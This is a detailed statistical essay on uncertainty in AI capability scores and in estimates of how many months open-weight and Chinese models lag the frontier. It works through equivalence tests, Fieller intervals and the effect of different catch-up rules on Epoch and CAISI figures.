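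With pairing, the difference still includes uncertainty from each model's own uneven results, because one refit may include Kimi's result on a benchmark and leave out GPT-5.5 Pro's.

As Wang points out, a single error bar per model can't show how the errors of different models are correlated. For example, three models could each have an interval of ±10 points. If two of them are close relatives whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, the interval on the difference between them has a half-width of only 4.5 points. If the third model's errors are independent, the interval on its difference from either relative has a half-width of 14 points. All three error bars would still look the same on a chart. Publishing the refits, or an interval for each pair that matters, would let readers compare the models correctly.

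### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

CAISI wanted to compare V4 Pro's running costs with those of an American model of similar capability. It chose GPT-5.4 mini, describing that model's score of 749 as "similar" to V4 Pro's 800. The interval for the difference, −3 to 105, doesn't establish that the models are similar, because it includes a gap of 100 points as well as zero. A small or noisy evaluation will often fail to find a difference, so a non-significant result alone is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

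No amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero. An equivalence test instead asks whether we can rule out every difference large enough to matter. Drug researchers developed the approach, sometimes to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which has three steps:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter.
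2. Test whether the data rule out a difference at or beyond the margin in one direction, then do the same for the other direction.
3. Call the models equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Running both tests at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

Suppose we had chosen a margin of 50 points on the CAISI scale, which would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to 57%. With independent errors, the 90% interval for V4 Pro's lead is 6 to 96 points. Its upper end is far beyond 50, so we can't call the models equivalent. Since the 95% interval includes zero, we can't call them different by the usual two-sided test either. Lakens calls such a result undetermined. The table compares it with three invented ones:

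| Difference, with 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 30 | −15 to 35 | equivalent |
| 25 ± 20 | 8 to 42 | different, but by too little to matter |
| 120 ± 54 | 75 to 165 | different, by more than the margin |
| 51 ± 54 (V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini) | 6 to 96 | undetermined |

Precise data often produce results like the one in the second row, which may look contradictory. In an example from Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale, and the equivalence margin is 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the result is undetermined. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the difference is both statistically significant and small enough for the groups to count as equivalent.

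One of the two tests did succeed for V4 Pro, ruling out that it is 50 or more points worse than GPT-5.4 mini. This result is called non-inferiority, and it may be all that a buyer looking for a cheaper model needs to know.

We have to fix the margin in advance because the conclusion can depend on it. With a margin of 100 points, the interval of 6 to 96 would fit inside it and the models would count as equivalent. But a 100-point gap would raise a 50% chance of success to 64%, which many users would notice. Lakens suggests that researchers without a practical or theoretical margin could use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This seems a poor fallback for a capability index, because a noisier evaluation would get a wider margin and "equivalent" would mean something different in each report.

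Demonstrating equivalence within 50 points would take more data than CAISI had. Even if the two models were exactly equal, the test would need a standard error of about 17 points on the difference to have an 80% chance of success. The standard error is currently 27.5, assuming independent errors, so the test would need roughly 2.6 times as much independent evidence. A successful run of GPT-5.4 mini on ARC-AGI-2 would be an obvious first addition, because it would fill in the missing domain.

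Equivalence tests are still uncommon in AI evaluation, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines them with paired comparisons. The method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check whether the procedure reports differences that are only noise.

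## Turning a gap in score into a gap in time

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5 on the CAISI scale, and the headline finding of CAISI's report was a lag of about eight months. To turn points into months, we need to know how fast the frontier was rising. That rate is also an estimate, so errors in the score, the rate or both can make a date wrong.

### Dividing by the slope

Suppose the frontier rises along a straight line, starting from a score of a and gaining b points a year. It reaches a score of y after t years, where:

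```
y = a + b × t      so      t = (y − a) / b
```

If our estimate of a score is e points too high, the date we infer from it is e/b years too late, where b is the trend's slope in points per year. At 15 ECI points a year, an error of 3 points shifts the date by 3/15 = 0.2 years, or 2.4 months. Score gaps convert in the same way, so a model g points below the frontier is g/b years behind it.

Fifteen points a year is a round figure for the recent pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the frontier rises by 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. One raw unit is about 24 ECI points, so the pace is about 13 ECI points a year, with an interval from 11 to 16. When the researchers allowed the slope to change, they found a steeper one after April 2024, equivalent to about 16 ECI points a year. The steeper the slope, the fewer months a given score error represents.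 Three points equal 3.3 months at 11 points a year and 2.3 months at 16.

The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 raw units of each other, and the researchers concluded that several leading companies were less than a year apart, probably only a few months. Dividing 0.2 units by the slope of 0.55 units per year gives 4.4 months. Using the two ends of the slope's interval gives 3.6 and 5.3 months.

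### Adding the error in the slope

The delta method combines the two sources of error by treating the ratio as linear near the estimates. Franz (2007) calls it the Taylor method in *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for one measured quantity divided by another.

Let L = g/b be the time gap. If the score gap is off by a small amount e_g and the slope by a small amount e_b, then:

```
error in L ≈ (e_g − L × e_b) / b
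```

The first term is the conversion we already had. The second has a minus sign because overestimating the slope makes the time gap look too short, and it grows with the length of the gap. Squaring this and averaging, as we did for the difference between two scores, gives:

```
Var(L) ≈ [Var(g) + L² × Var(b) − 2L × Cov(g, b)] / b²
```

In an invented example, the score gap is 8 ± 3 ECI points and the slope is 15 ± 3 points a year, both with 95% intervals and independent errors. The slope's ±20% uncertainty is about the same as in the Rosetta Stone paper. The time gap is 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. The score error contributes 2.4 months and the slope error 1.3 months, which combine to √(2.4² + 1.3²) = 2.7 months. Ignoring the slope error would have made little difference, changing the result from 6.4 ± 2.7 months to 6.4 ± 2.4 months.

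With a score gap of 30 ± 3 points, the time gap would be two years. The score error would still contribute 2.4 months to the uncertainty, but the slope error would contribute 4.8 months. In this example, the two contributions are equal when the time gap is one year. For the gaps of a few months that people usually discuss, more precise scores would help more than a more precise slope.

### Fieller's interval

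The delta method always gives a symmetric interval, but dividing a gap in score by an uncertain slope gives an asymmetric range of times. The Rosetta Stone paper uses its central slope to forecast a rise of 1.65 raw units over the three years to October 2028. The same rise would take about 2.5 years at the upper end of the slope's interval and about 3.7 years at the lower end, so the frontier could reach that level about six months early or eight months late.

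Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the straight-line approximation by testing every possible time gap. If the true gap is L, then g − L × b should be zero apart from errors. Let G and B be the 95% half-widths for the score gap and the slope. With independent errors, we keep every value of L that satisfies:

```
(g − L × b)² ≤ G² + L² × B²
```

The two ends of the interval are the solutions of a quadratic equation. The table keeps the score gap at 8 ± 3 points and makes the slope less and less certain:

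| Slope, in points a year | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ± 3 | 3.7 to 9.1 months | 3.9 to 9.5 months |
| 15 ± 12 | 0.7 to 12.1 months | 3.0 to 32.6 months |
| 15 ± 16 | −0.8 to 13.6 months | 2.7 months or more, with no upper limit |

With a well-known slope, the methods nearly agree. In the second row, the slope could be as low as 3 points a year, and a frontier that slow would need years to gain 8 points. Fieller's interval includes that possibility and is very lopsided. In the last row, the slope's interval includes zero. A frontier that barely rises could take any length of time to cover the gap, so the data set no upper limit. (The equation also allows negative gaps of more than eight years, which correspond to a falling frontier. We can ignore them because a running record can't fall.)

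Franz explains that intervals without an upper limit cannot be avoided, because a method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can produce intervals that contain the true value much less often than the stated confidence level. The delta method has this problem, and so does an ordinary bootstrap that calculates a date in each refit and uses two percentiles of those dates as the limits. Reporting Fieller's interval only when it is finite causes the same problem.

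Fieller's interval is finite whenever the slope's own interval excludes zero. The slope in the Rosetta Stone paper easily meets this condition, but a slope fitted to a few recent models might not. With four models, a fitted line leaves only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.3. A standard error of 2.8 points a year would be enough to put us in the second row of the table.

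### The eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. To see how much the ± 28 points on V4 Pro's score matter, we can treat GPT-5 as exactly equal to V4 Pro and put both at 800. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and came out about 8.5 months after GPT-5, so:

```
slope:   460 points / 8.5 months ≈ 54 points a month
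error:   28 points / 54 points a month ≈ 0.5 months
```

This is arithmetic on two data points, not a fitted trend, and it can't confirm the eight-month gap. We assumed that V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, so dividing 460 by 54 returns the 8.5 months we started with. The calculation only shows that an error of 28 points corresponds to about half a month at this pace. If GPT-5's score had the same error and the two errors were independent, the difference between the models would be uncertain by 40 points, or 0.7 months. CAISI's rounding to "about 8 months" introduces an error of similar size.

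The frontier may also have risen unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-5. If it was the best American model at the time, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month between those two releases and by about 100 a month afterwards. At 33 points a month, ± 28 points would correspond to ± 0.8 months.

In all these versions, the error from the score is small compared with the eight-month gap. The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro is level with models only about two months older.

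### What the trend bands add

CAISI also wrote that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. This lag is the horizontal distance between two trend lines. If the lines are not parallel, the lag changes with the capability level at which we measure it.

In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a line by least squares to each country's frontier models and put a shaded band around each line. It started with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model built to reason at length before answering. A model counted as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier release from the same country.

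A fitted line is most certain near the average date of its data. Further away, a small error in the slope tilts the line and moves it up or down. For n models with release dates tᵢ and an average date t̄, the standard error of the line's height at date t is:

```
s × √( 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )
```

Here s is the typical vertical distance between a model and the line. An ordinary 95% band multiplies this standard error by a value from the t distribution, about 2.4 for eight models. The band holds for one date we chose in advance.

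CAISI used a Working–Hotelling band, which covers the whole line at once with 95% confidence and so needs a larger multiplier than a pointwise band (3.2 for eight models). As CAISI explains, we can reject at the 95% level any straight trend that leaves the shaded region at any point.

To read an interval for a date from such a chart, we draw a horizontal line at the chosen score and note the dates at which it enters and leaves the band. With an ordinary band, these dates are the ends of Fieller's interval for the date when the trend reached that score. Fox (1991), in *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models*, applied Fieller's theorem to reading values from a fitted line in this way. If the band is so wide that the horizontal line never leaves it on one side, the interval has no limit on that side. A Working–Hotelling band gives a wider interval, but the stated confidence holds however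 many scores we look up.

Suppose eight frontier models came out at two-month intervals, the fitted line rises by 40 points a month, and the models typically lie 60 points above or below it. The best estimate of when the trend reached a score 200 points above its midpoint is five months after the middle date. The ordinary band gives an interval from 3.4 to 7.5 months, and the Working–Hotelling band gives 3.0 to 8.6. The half-month for V4 Pro leaves out this error, which may be larger, because converting ± 28 points with a fixed slope treats the line as known. A score of 800 ± 28 would also replace the horizontal line with a strip 56 points tall, which widens the interval further.

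The band describes where the average trend might lie, so a new model can land outside it without contradicting the fit. The band also depends on the assumption that progress since o1 has followed a straight line.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with specific models rather than using the trend lines to state a lag in months. It described GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. Because CAISI named the models, readers know which release dates the claims depend on, but it did not say how close two scores must be to count as similar.

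### Doublings instead of points

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so we have to count doublings before converting to months. If the horizon doubles every D months, the time between a horizon of H₁ and a longer one of H₂ is:

```
time gap = D × log₂(H₂ / H₁)
```

METR's interval for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower end, which is 2.7 doublings. The interval covers nearly 11 months of progress if the doubling time is four months, and about 8 months if it is 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024.

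Two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had even wider intervals when measured in doublings. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the one for Opus 4.5 is from METR's first estimate for that model, in December 2025.

| Model | 95% interval | Doublings | Width at 4 months a doubling | Width at 89 days a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
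| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 20.4 hours | 3.5 | 14 months | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 15 months | 11 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 months | 8 months |

These are full widths, so the error on either side of the estimate is smaller. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and its interval extends 1.2 doublings below that and 2.5 above. If the trend doubles every four months, it could have reached the model's true level about five months earlier than the estimate implies, or ten months later.

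The intervals extend so far upward because METR's tests had too few tasks that these models failed. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Cotra, who works at METR, says the set contains few very long tasks and that their human completion times are more often guesses. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." About two-thirds of Mythos Preview's interval, counted in doublings, lies above 16 hours, beyond which METR doesn't consider its measurements reliable.

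Mythos Preview was still the newest model in METR's tracker in August 2026. METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The new test set adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

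At 3.6 months per doubling, Mythos Preview's interval would cover just under 10 months. The interval includes a 40-hour work week, so we can't use these figures to say how many doublings separate Mythos Preview from Astra. The two measurements also come from different sets of tasks.

### The frontier moves in steps

A trend line rises a little every day, but the real frontier stays flat until someone releases a better model. The frontier therefore always first reaches a given score on a release date. A small change in the score may leave that date unchanged or move it by months.

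Among the notable models listed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o3 and Grok 4 have a raw capability of 2.51 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a trailing model scores 2.50, the frontier had reached its level by the time o3 came out in April 2025, but if it scores 2.52, the frontier didn't reach its level until GPT-5 came out in August. That difference of half an ECI point moves the date by almost four months, although it is worth less than two weeks on the paper's trend line. Raising the score from 2.52 to 2.65, about 3 ECI points, doesn't move the date at all.

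METR's data has similar steps. The estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Going by the point estimates, the frontier passed every horizon between about 6 and 12 hours on the same day in February 2026. A trend that doubles every four months would have taken four months to cover that range.

A confidence interval for such a date can be misleading even if the calculation is correct. Suppose that V4 Pro and GPT-5 have the same estimated score, and that the next American record after GPT-5 was GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GPT-5 would score at least as high as V4 Pro in about half of the refits, giving a lag of about 8.5 months, and lower in the rest, giving a lag of between four and five months. The average lag, about 6.5 months, corresponds to October 2025, when in this example nobody released a record model. It would be clearer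 to list the possible dates and the share of refits that gives each one.

The lag also grows by one day every day until the trailing group beats its own best score. If V4 Pro remained the best Chinese model until GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the lag behind the American frontier would have grown from 8.5 months to about 10, then dropped to about six with that release. All three figures could be correct for their dates. A trend line averages over these jumps, which helps describe the usual lag but can give the wrong date for a particular model.

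An important advantage of reading dates from the steps is that it needs only the order of the scores. Each model is matched to the first earlier model with an equal or higher score, so stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the date. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, "15 points a year" may mean different things at different parts of the scale. Dividing by a slope therefore requires progress to be close to a straight line on the chosen scale, at least over the period in question.

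The two approaches can also give different average lags. At 15 points a year, the average gap of 8 ECI points that Epoch found between open and closed models converts to 6.4 months. When Epoch compared release dates, it reported a lag of four months under its main catch-up rule and six under the stricter one.

### When a model came out and when it existed

All these dates are release dates. CAISI and the Rosetta Stone paper both define the frontier by released models, so we can't tell from their charts when a developer first had a model with a given capability.

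Some developers have stronger models than the ones they sell. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, November 2026) discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic that included unreleased models. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier pace, so including private models can change the estimated slope as well as the dates.

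For a comparison between two groups, the delay before release matters only if it differs between them:

```
lag in development = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay
```

If an American company kept a model private for three months before release and a Chinese company kept its model private for one month, a release lag of 8.5 months would mean a development lag of 10.5 months. If both companies waited three months, the two lags would be the same.

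The date of a measurement can also differ from the model's release date. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and sometimes publishes the result long after the model's release. It added GPT-5.2 to its tracker in February 2026, about two months after the model came out. Its August list of recent models without a time horizon included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. If an untested model was the first to reach a level, the chart will show the frontier reaching that level later than it did. So even if every score is exact, the chart gives only the latest possible date for when a capability first became available.

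## Rules for deciding when one group of models has caught up with another

The same scores can give different dates depending on the catch-up rule, which is the condition under which a later model counts as having reached an earlier one's level. In Epoch's May table, GLM-5.1, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, scores 149.94 and GPT-5 scores 150.00. If we treat them as level, closed models moved ahead of GLM-5.1 on October 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. If we count 149.94 as lower than 150.00, they moved ahead two months earlier, with GPT-5 itself.

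### How Epoch arrived at four months

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards carried out the study behind the four-month figure. They worked through the 148 days from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and did the following for each one:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released by that day.
2. Compare it with each model that once held the overall record, using paired bootstrap refits.
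3. Count the open model as having caught up with an old record-holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.
4. Find the most recent date on which the record-holder was a model that the open one had caught up with. The lag is the number of days since then.

The daily lags averaged four months. Epoch AI adds that the average would be six months if the open model's point estimate had to be higher than the older model's. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch published no interval for the lag in months.

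On February 15, the choice of rule could change the measured lag by more than three months. The best open-weight model was Kimi K2.5, at 148.22. By point estimate, it had passed o3-pro (148.13) but not GPT-5. The frontier had been above its level since GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, so the lag was 192 days, or 6.3 months. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were about two points ahead of K2.5, so K2.5 may well have beaten both in more than 5% of refits. In that case, the lag starts on November 18, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and is 89 days, or 2.9 months.

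### Why noisier scores shorten the lag

Epoch uses a one-sided significance test. It counts a model as having caught up with the old record-holder unless the record-holder scores higher in more than 95% of the refits, even where an equivalence test would be inconclusive. Noisier data make that threshold harder to reach and therefore shorten the measured lag.

We can work out the size of the effect for a frontier that rises smoothly by b points a year. Let g be the score gap between the frontier and the open model, and let s be the standard error of the paired difference between the open model and an old record-holder. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the centre. The open model therefore wins 5% of the refits against a record-holder whose estimate is 1.645 × s points higher, and the rule has the same effect as adding that many points to the open model's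 score:

```
open model must win 5% of refits:     lag = (g − 1.645 × s) / b
open model's estimate must be higher: lag = g / b
open model must win 95% of refits:    lag = (g + 1.645 × s) / b
```

The 5% rule gives a shorter lag than the point-estimate rule, by 1.645 × s / b. Epoch's two figures differ by two months, so if b is 15 points a year, s is about 1.5 points. Epoch rounded both figures, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from one to three months, which would put s between 0.8 and 2.3. If s is 1.5, a rule that required the open model to win 95% of refits would give a lag of about eight months.

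| Share of refits the open model must win | Lag on a smooth frontier |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 5.2 months |
| 50% (point estimate) | 6.0 months |
| 75% | 6.8 months |
| 95% | 8.0 months |

These figures are arithmetic on a smooth frontier, and Epoch published only the four and the six.

If s were 3 points instead of 1.5, the 5% rule would give a lag of two months. At about 4.6 points the lag would disappear, even though the estimated score gap would be unchanged. More precise testing that halved s to 0.75 points would lengthen the lag to five months, which a reader could easily mistake for open-weight models falling behind. The same problem affects comparisons between editions. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and a score gap of around 7 points, and a change in noise could explain part of the later increase in the lag.

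Models with few or inconsistent scores benefit most from the 5% rule. Qwen3-Max, a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an estimate of 144.94 in the May table, almost 7 points below Kimi K2.6, but its interval extends to 159.43, slightly above the upper bound for K2.6. If Alibaba had released Qwen3-Max's weights, the 5% rule might have placed it about as close to the frontier as K2.6.

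Noise in the closed models' scores can shorten the measured lag too, because Epoch looks for the most recent closed model that an open-weight model matches. GPT-5.2 Pro came out three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro and scored 0.74 points higher, but its interval extends 4.0 points below its estimate, compared with 2.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. An open-weight model could therefore fail the test against Gemini 3 Pro but pass it against GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch would then use the later date.

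### The rules applied to actual releases

The real frontier moves in steps, so the smooth formula is only a guide. We can also run the daily procedure on the scores and release dates in the May table, assuming that every paired difference has a bell-shaped error with a standard error of 1.5 points:

| Rule | Smooth frontier | Actual releases |
|---|---|---|
| Open model wins at least 5% of refits | 4 months | 4.3 months |
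| Open model has the higher point estimate | 6 months | 7.0 months |
| Open model wins at least 95% of refits | 8 months | about 10 months |

The 4.3-month figure agrees with Epoch's main result, and any s from about 1.2 to 2.1 points would also give a figure that rounds to four. The seven-month figure doesn't match Epoch's six, and Epoch's notes on method don't explain why.

The point-estimate result is also sensitive to small differences in score. Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model on 70 of the 148 days, and it beat o3-pro by only 0.09 points. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, the average lag would have been about eight months instead of seven.

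The 8-point score gap provides a rough check that doesn't depend on a catch-up rule. At 15 points a year, the gap converts to 6.4 months and its 90% interval to 5.6 to 8.8 months, which excludes four months. For 8 points to equal four months, the frontier would have to rise by 24 points a year. In the May table, it rose by 9.35 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 13 points a year. At that pace, 8 points take 7.3 months. This check again assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, and it ignores the error in the slope, but it suggests that four months is too short as a central estimate.

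Epoch AI has since reported longer lags on narrower tests. Its *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of cybersecurity tests. On a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. These tests cover different subjects from the general index, which may explain the longer lags, but switching from the 5% rule to point estimates would be enough to change the lag by two or three months.

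### The case for the lenient rule

The 5% rule measures how long closed models have been clearly ahead. On each day, every record-holder since the start of the lag was significantly better than the best open-weight model. This is a reasonable measure because anyone who claims that closed models have a lead should have evidence for it, and the rule counts only the part of the lead that the data can establish. Read this way, Epoch's result means that the lead is at least about four months. This figure is cautious, although the average of 148 daily lower limits is not an exact 95% limit for the average lead.

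The 5% rule gives the earliest plausible date given the data, so it also suits people who would rather be warned too early than too late. Suppose a government wants to know when anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-5. If it waits until an open-weight model is significantly better than GPT-5, it may react months after the capability became available.

A third argument is that small differences in point estimates mean very little. Scores of 149.94 for GLM-5.1 and 150.00 for GPT-5 don't show that GLM-5.1 failed to reach GPT-5's level. The 5% rule avoids that conclusion, but it also has a sharp cutoff, since an open-weight model that wins 5.1% of refits counts as having caught up and one that wins 4.9% does not.

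These are good reasons to publish the four-month figure, but they don't make it the best single estimate of the lag. On a smooth frontier, errors in the scores make a lag based on point estimates too long about as often as too short, whereas the 5% rule consistently shortens it. Epoch also says that unreleased models and the choice of benchmarks may cause its method to understate the true gap, which would add to the rule's shortening effect.

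### Three ways to date Kimi K2.6

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. Its point estimate of 151.60 is between those of GPT-5 Pro (150.21) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.45). The closed frontier passed K2.6's level when Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025, so K2.6 was 153 days (5.0 months) behind when it was released.

Another convention is to count from the release of the most recent record-holder that K2.6 had beaten. That was GPT-5 Pro, released on October 7, which gives a lag of 195 days, or 6.4 months. The two conventions count from opposite ends of the six weeks during which GPT-5 Pro held the record. The other lags in this comparison use the first convention, which follows Epoch's description.

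The second way to date K2.6 is to find its lag at both ends of its single-model interval. At 148.44, it would have been behind since GPT-5 came out, a lag of 256 days, or 8.4 months. At 159.28, it would have been ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73), the best closed model on that day, and the lag would have been zero. The range of zero to eight months is probably too wide, because this method holds the closed models' scores fixed even though their errors are partly correlated with K2.6's.

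A paired comparison would be the best of the three, but Epoch hasn't published the refits. What we can do is calculate how large s would have to be for K2.6 to pass the 5% test against each closed record-holder:

| Record-holder | Lead over K2.6 | Smallest s for K2.6 to pass | Lag if K2.6 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.85 points | 1.1 points | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.59 points | 1.6 points | 2.4 months |
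| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.29 points | 2.6 points | 2.0 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.03 points | 3.1 points | 1.5 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.13 points | 3.7 points | none |

If the standard error, s, is 1.5, K2.6 has caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and its lag is 4.3 months. If s is 1.6, K2.6 has also caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro and its lag is 2.4 months. The 0.1-point increase in s shortens the lag by almost two months.

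A standard error of about 1.5 points for the difference between two models is plausible. In Epoch's September edition, K2.6's 90% interval is 3.2 points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1 point. If two models have independent errors of that size, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 points. This is only a loose check, because the September edition uses a different method.

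The example also shows why Epoch needed paired refits. If the errors are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the gap between K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro includes zero. K2.6 would then have passed the 5% test against the best closed model in the table, and open-weight models would have had no lag.

Informal trackers usually go by point estimates. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) matches each open-weight record-holder with the earliest closed model that had an equal or higher score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another capability index. This comparison puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas CAISI put it about eight months behind. GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* applies a similar comparison to ECI scores and notes that the resulting curve differs noticeably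 from one based on the Artificial Analysis index. The choice of index can therefore matter as much as the choice of rule.

Lags measured only on release days tend to be shorter than Epoch's daily average, which also counts the days between releases, when the lag grows. By point estimate, K2.6's lag grew from 5.0 months on its release date to 6.3 months on May 28.

### Timing fixed thresholds

Another method sets score levels in advance, for example every 5% on a benchmark. For each level, the analyst measures the time from when the first closed model reaches it to when the first open-weight model does. If the same two models are the first to reach several levels, the analyst counts the pair only once, because those results all come from the same two releases.

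Analysts usually apply this method to individual benchmarks, but we can also try it on the ECI scores in the May table:

| ECI level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 140 | o1, December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), May 2025 | 5.3 months |
| 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version), July 2025 | 4.0 months |
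| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| 155 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | none by May 28, 2026 | more than 3.7 months |

By point estimate, K2.6 was five months behind on its release date, measured at its own score of 151.60. The table's figure of 8.4 months is also correct, but it is how long open-weight models took to reach 150, a level K2.6 overshot when it crossed it.

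The method uses neither a slope nor a standard error, so noise doesn't automatically make open-weight models look closer. But the result depends on which levels we choose. GPT-5 is fixed at exactly 150, so raising the level from 150 to 150.1 would make GPT-5 Pro the first closed model to reach it and shorten the lag from 8.4 months to 6.4. Using many levels makes any one choice matter less, although neighbouring levels often involve the same models and so add less information than independent ones would.

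Missing results are a bigger problem on individual benchmarks. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that could have crossed a level, the lag is measured to a later model that was tested, which makes it look too long. A missing closed model makes the lag look too short. Analysts have to judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed first, and drop the level if so. Even with complete results, the first model to cross a level is more likely than others to have had a lucky score.

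### Looking backward and looking forward

The 8.4-month gap at level 150 began in August 2025, when a closed model reached that level, and ended in April 2026, when an open-weight model did. We could assign the gap to either date. If we assign it to April 2026, it is a backward-looking gap, which measures how long before then closed models had reached the same level. If we assign it to August 2025, it is a forward-looking gap, which measures how long open-weight models took to catch up.

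The two are equal if both groups improve at the same steady pace. Otherwise they depend on different slopes:

```
backward-looking gap = score gap / closed models' points per year
forward-looking gap  = score gap / open models' points per year
```

If open-weight models trail closed models by 8 points and closed models have been gaining 15 points a year, the backward-looking gap is 6.4 months. Open-weight models will need 8 months to reach today's closed frontier if they gain 12 points a year, or 4.8 months if they gain 20. Epoch's four months is a backward-looking gap, so we can't use it to predict when an open-weight model will match GPT-5.5 Pro without also assuming how fast open-weight models will improve.

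For recent closed models, the forward-looking gap is often unknown because nobody has matched them yet. On May 28, level 155 had gone unmatched for 112 days. An average of only completed gaps would leave this one out. It would also make the newest gaps look short, because a gap that opened in February 2026 could be included only if it had closed within four months. The analyst should instead record each unfinished gap as a minimum, such as "more than 3.7 months" for level 155.

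A gap that has not yet closed can still be informative. Eleven months after o1-preview, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reported that open-weight models had still not matched the gains of OpenAI's o1 models on the tasks it considered. In Epoch's May table, DeepSeek-R1 had passed o1-preview after four months. Both results can be right, because an open-weight model can match a closed one on a general index and still trail it on particular tasks.

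### The seven-month gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI used a different catch-up rule for its comparison of American and Chinese models, which covers 2023 to December 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model and calculated how long it had been since the leading American model was at the same level or lower. Epoch treated two models as level if their scores were within 1 ECI point, and it did not use a bootstrap. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

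The maximum comes from GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it on the ECI until May 2024.

The 4-to-14-month range spans the shortest to the longest gap that Epoch found on any day. It describes how the gap changed over time and is not a confidence interval for the average. If Epoch had measured every score perfectly, the confidence interval for the average over those days would shrink to a single value, but the daily gaps would still vary. Extending the study can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, whereas more data would usually narrow a confidence interval. The range yaroslavvb gives for open-weight record-holders, 2.2 to 9.8 months, is of the same kind.

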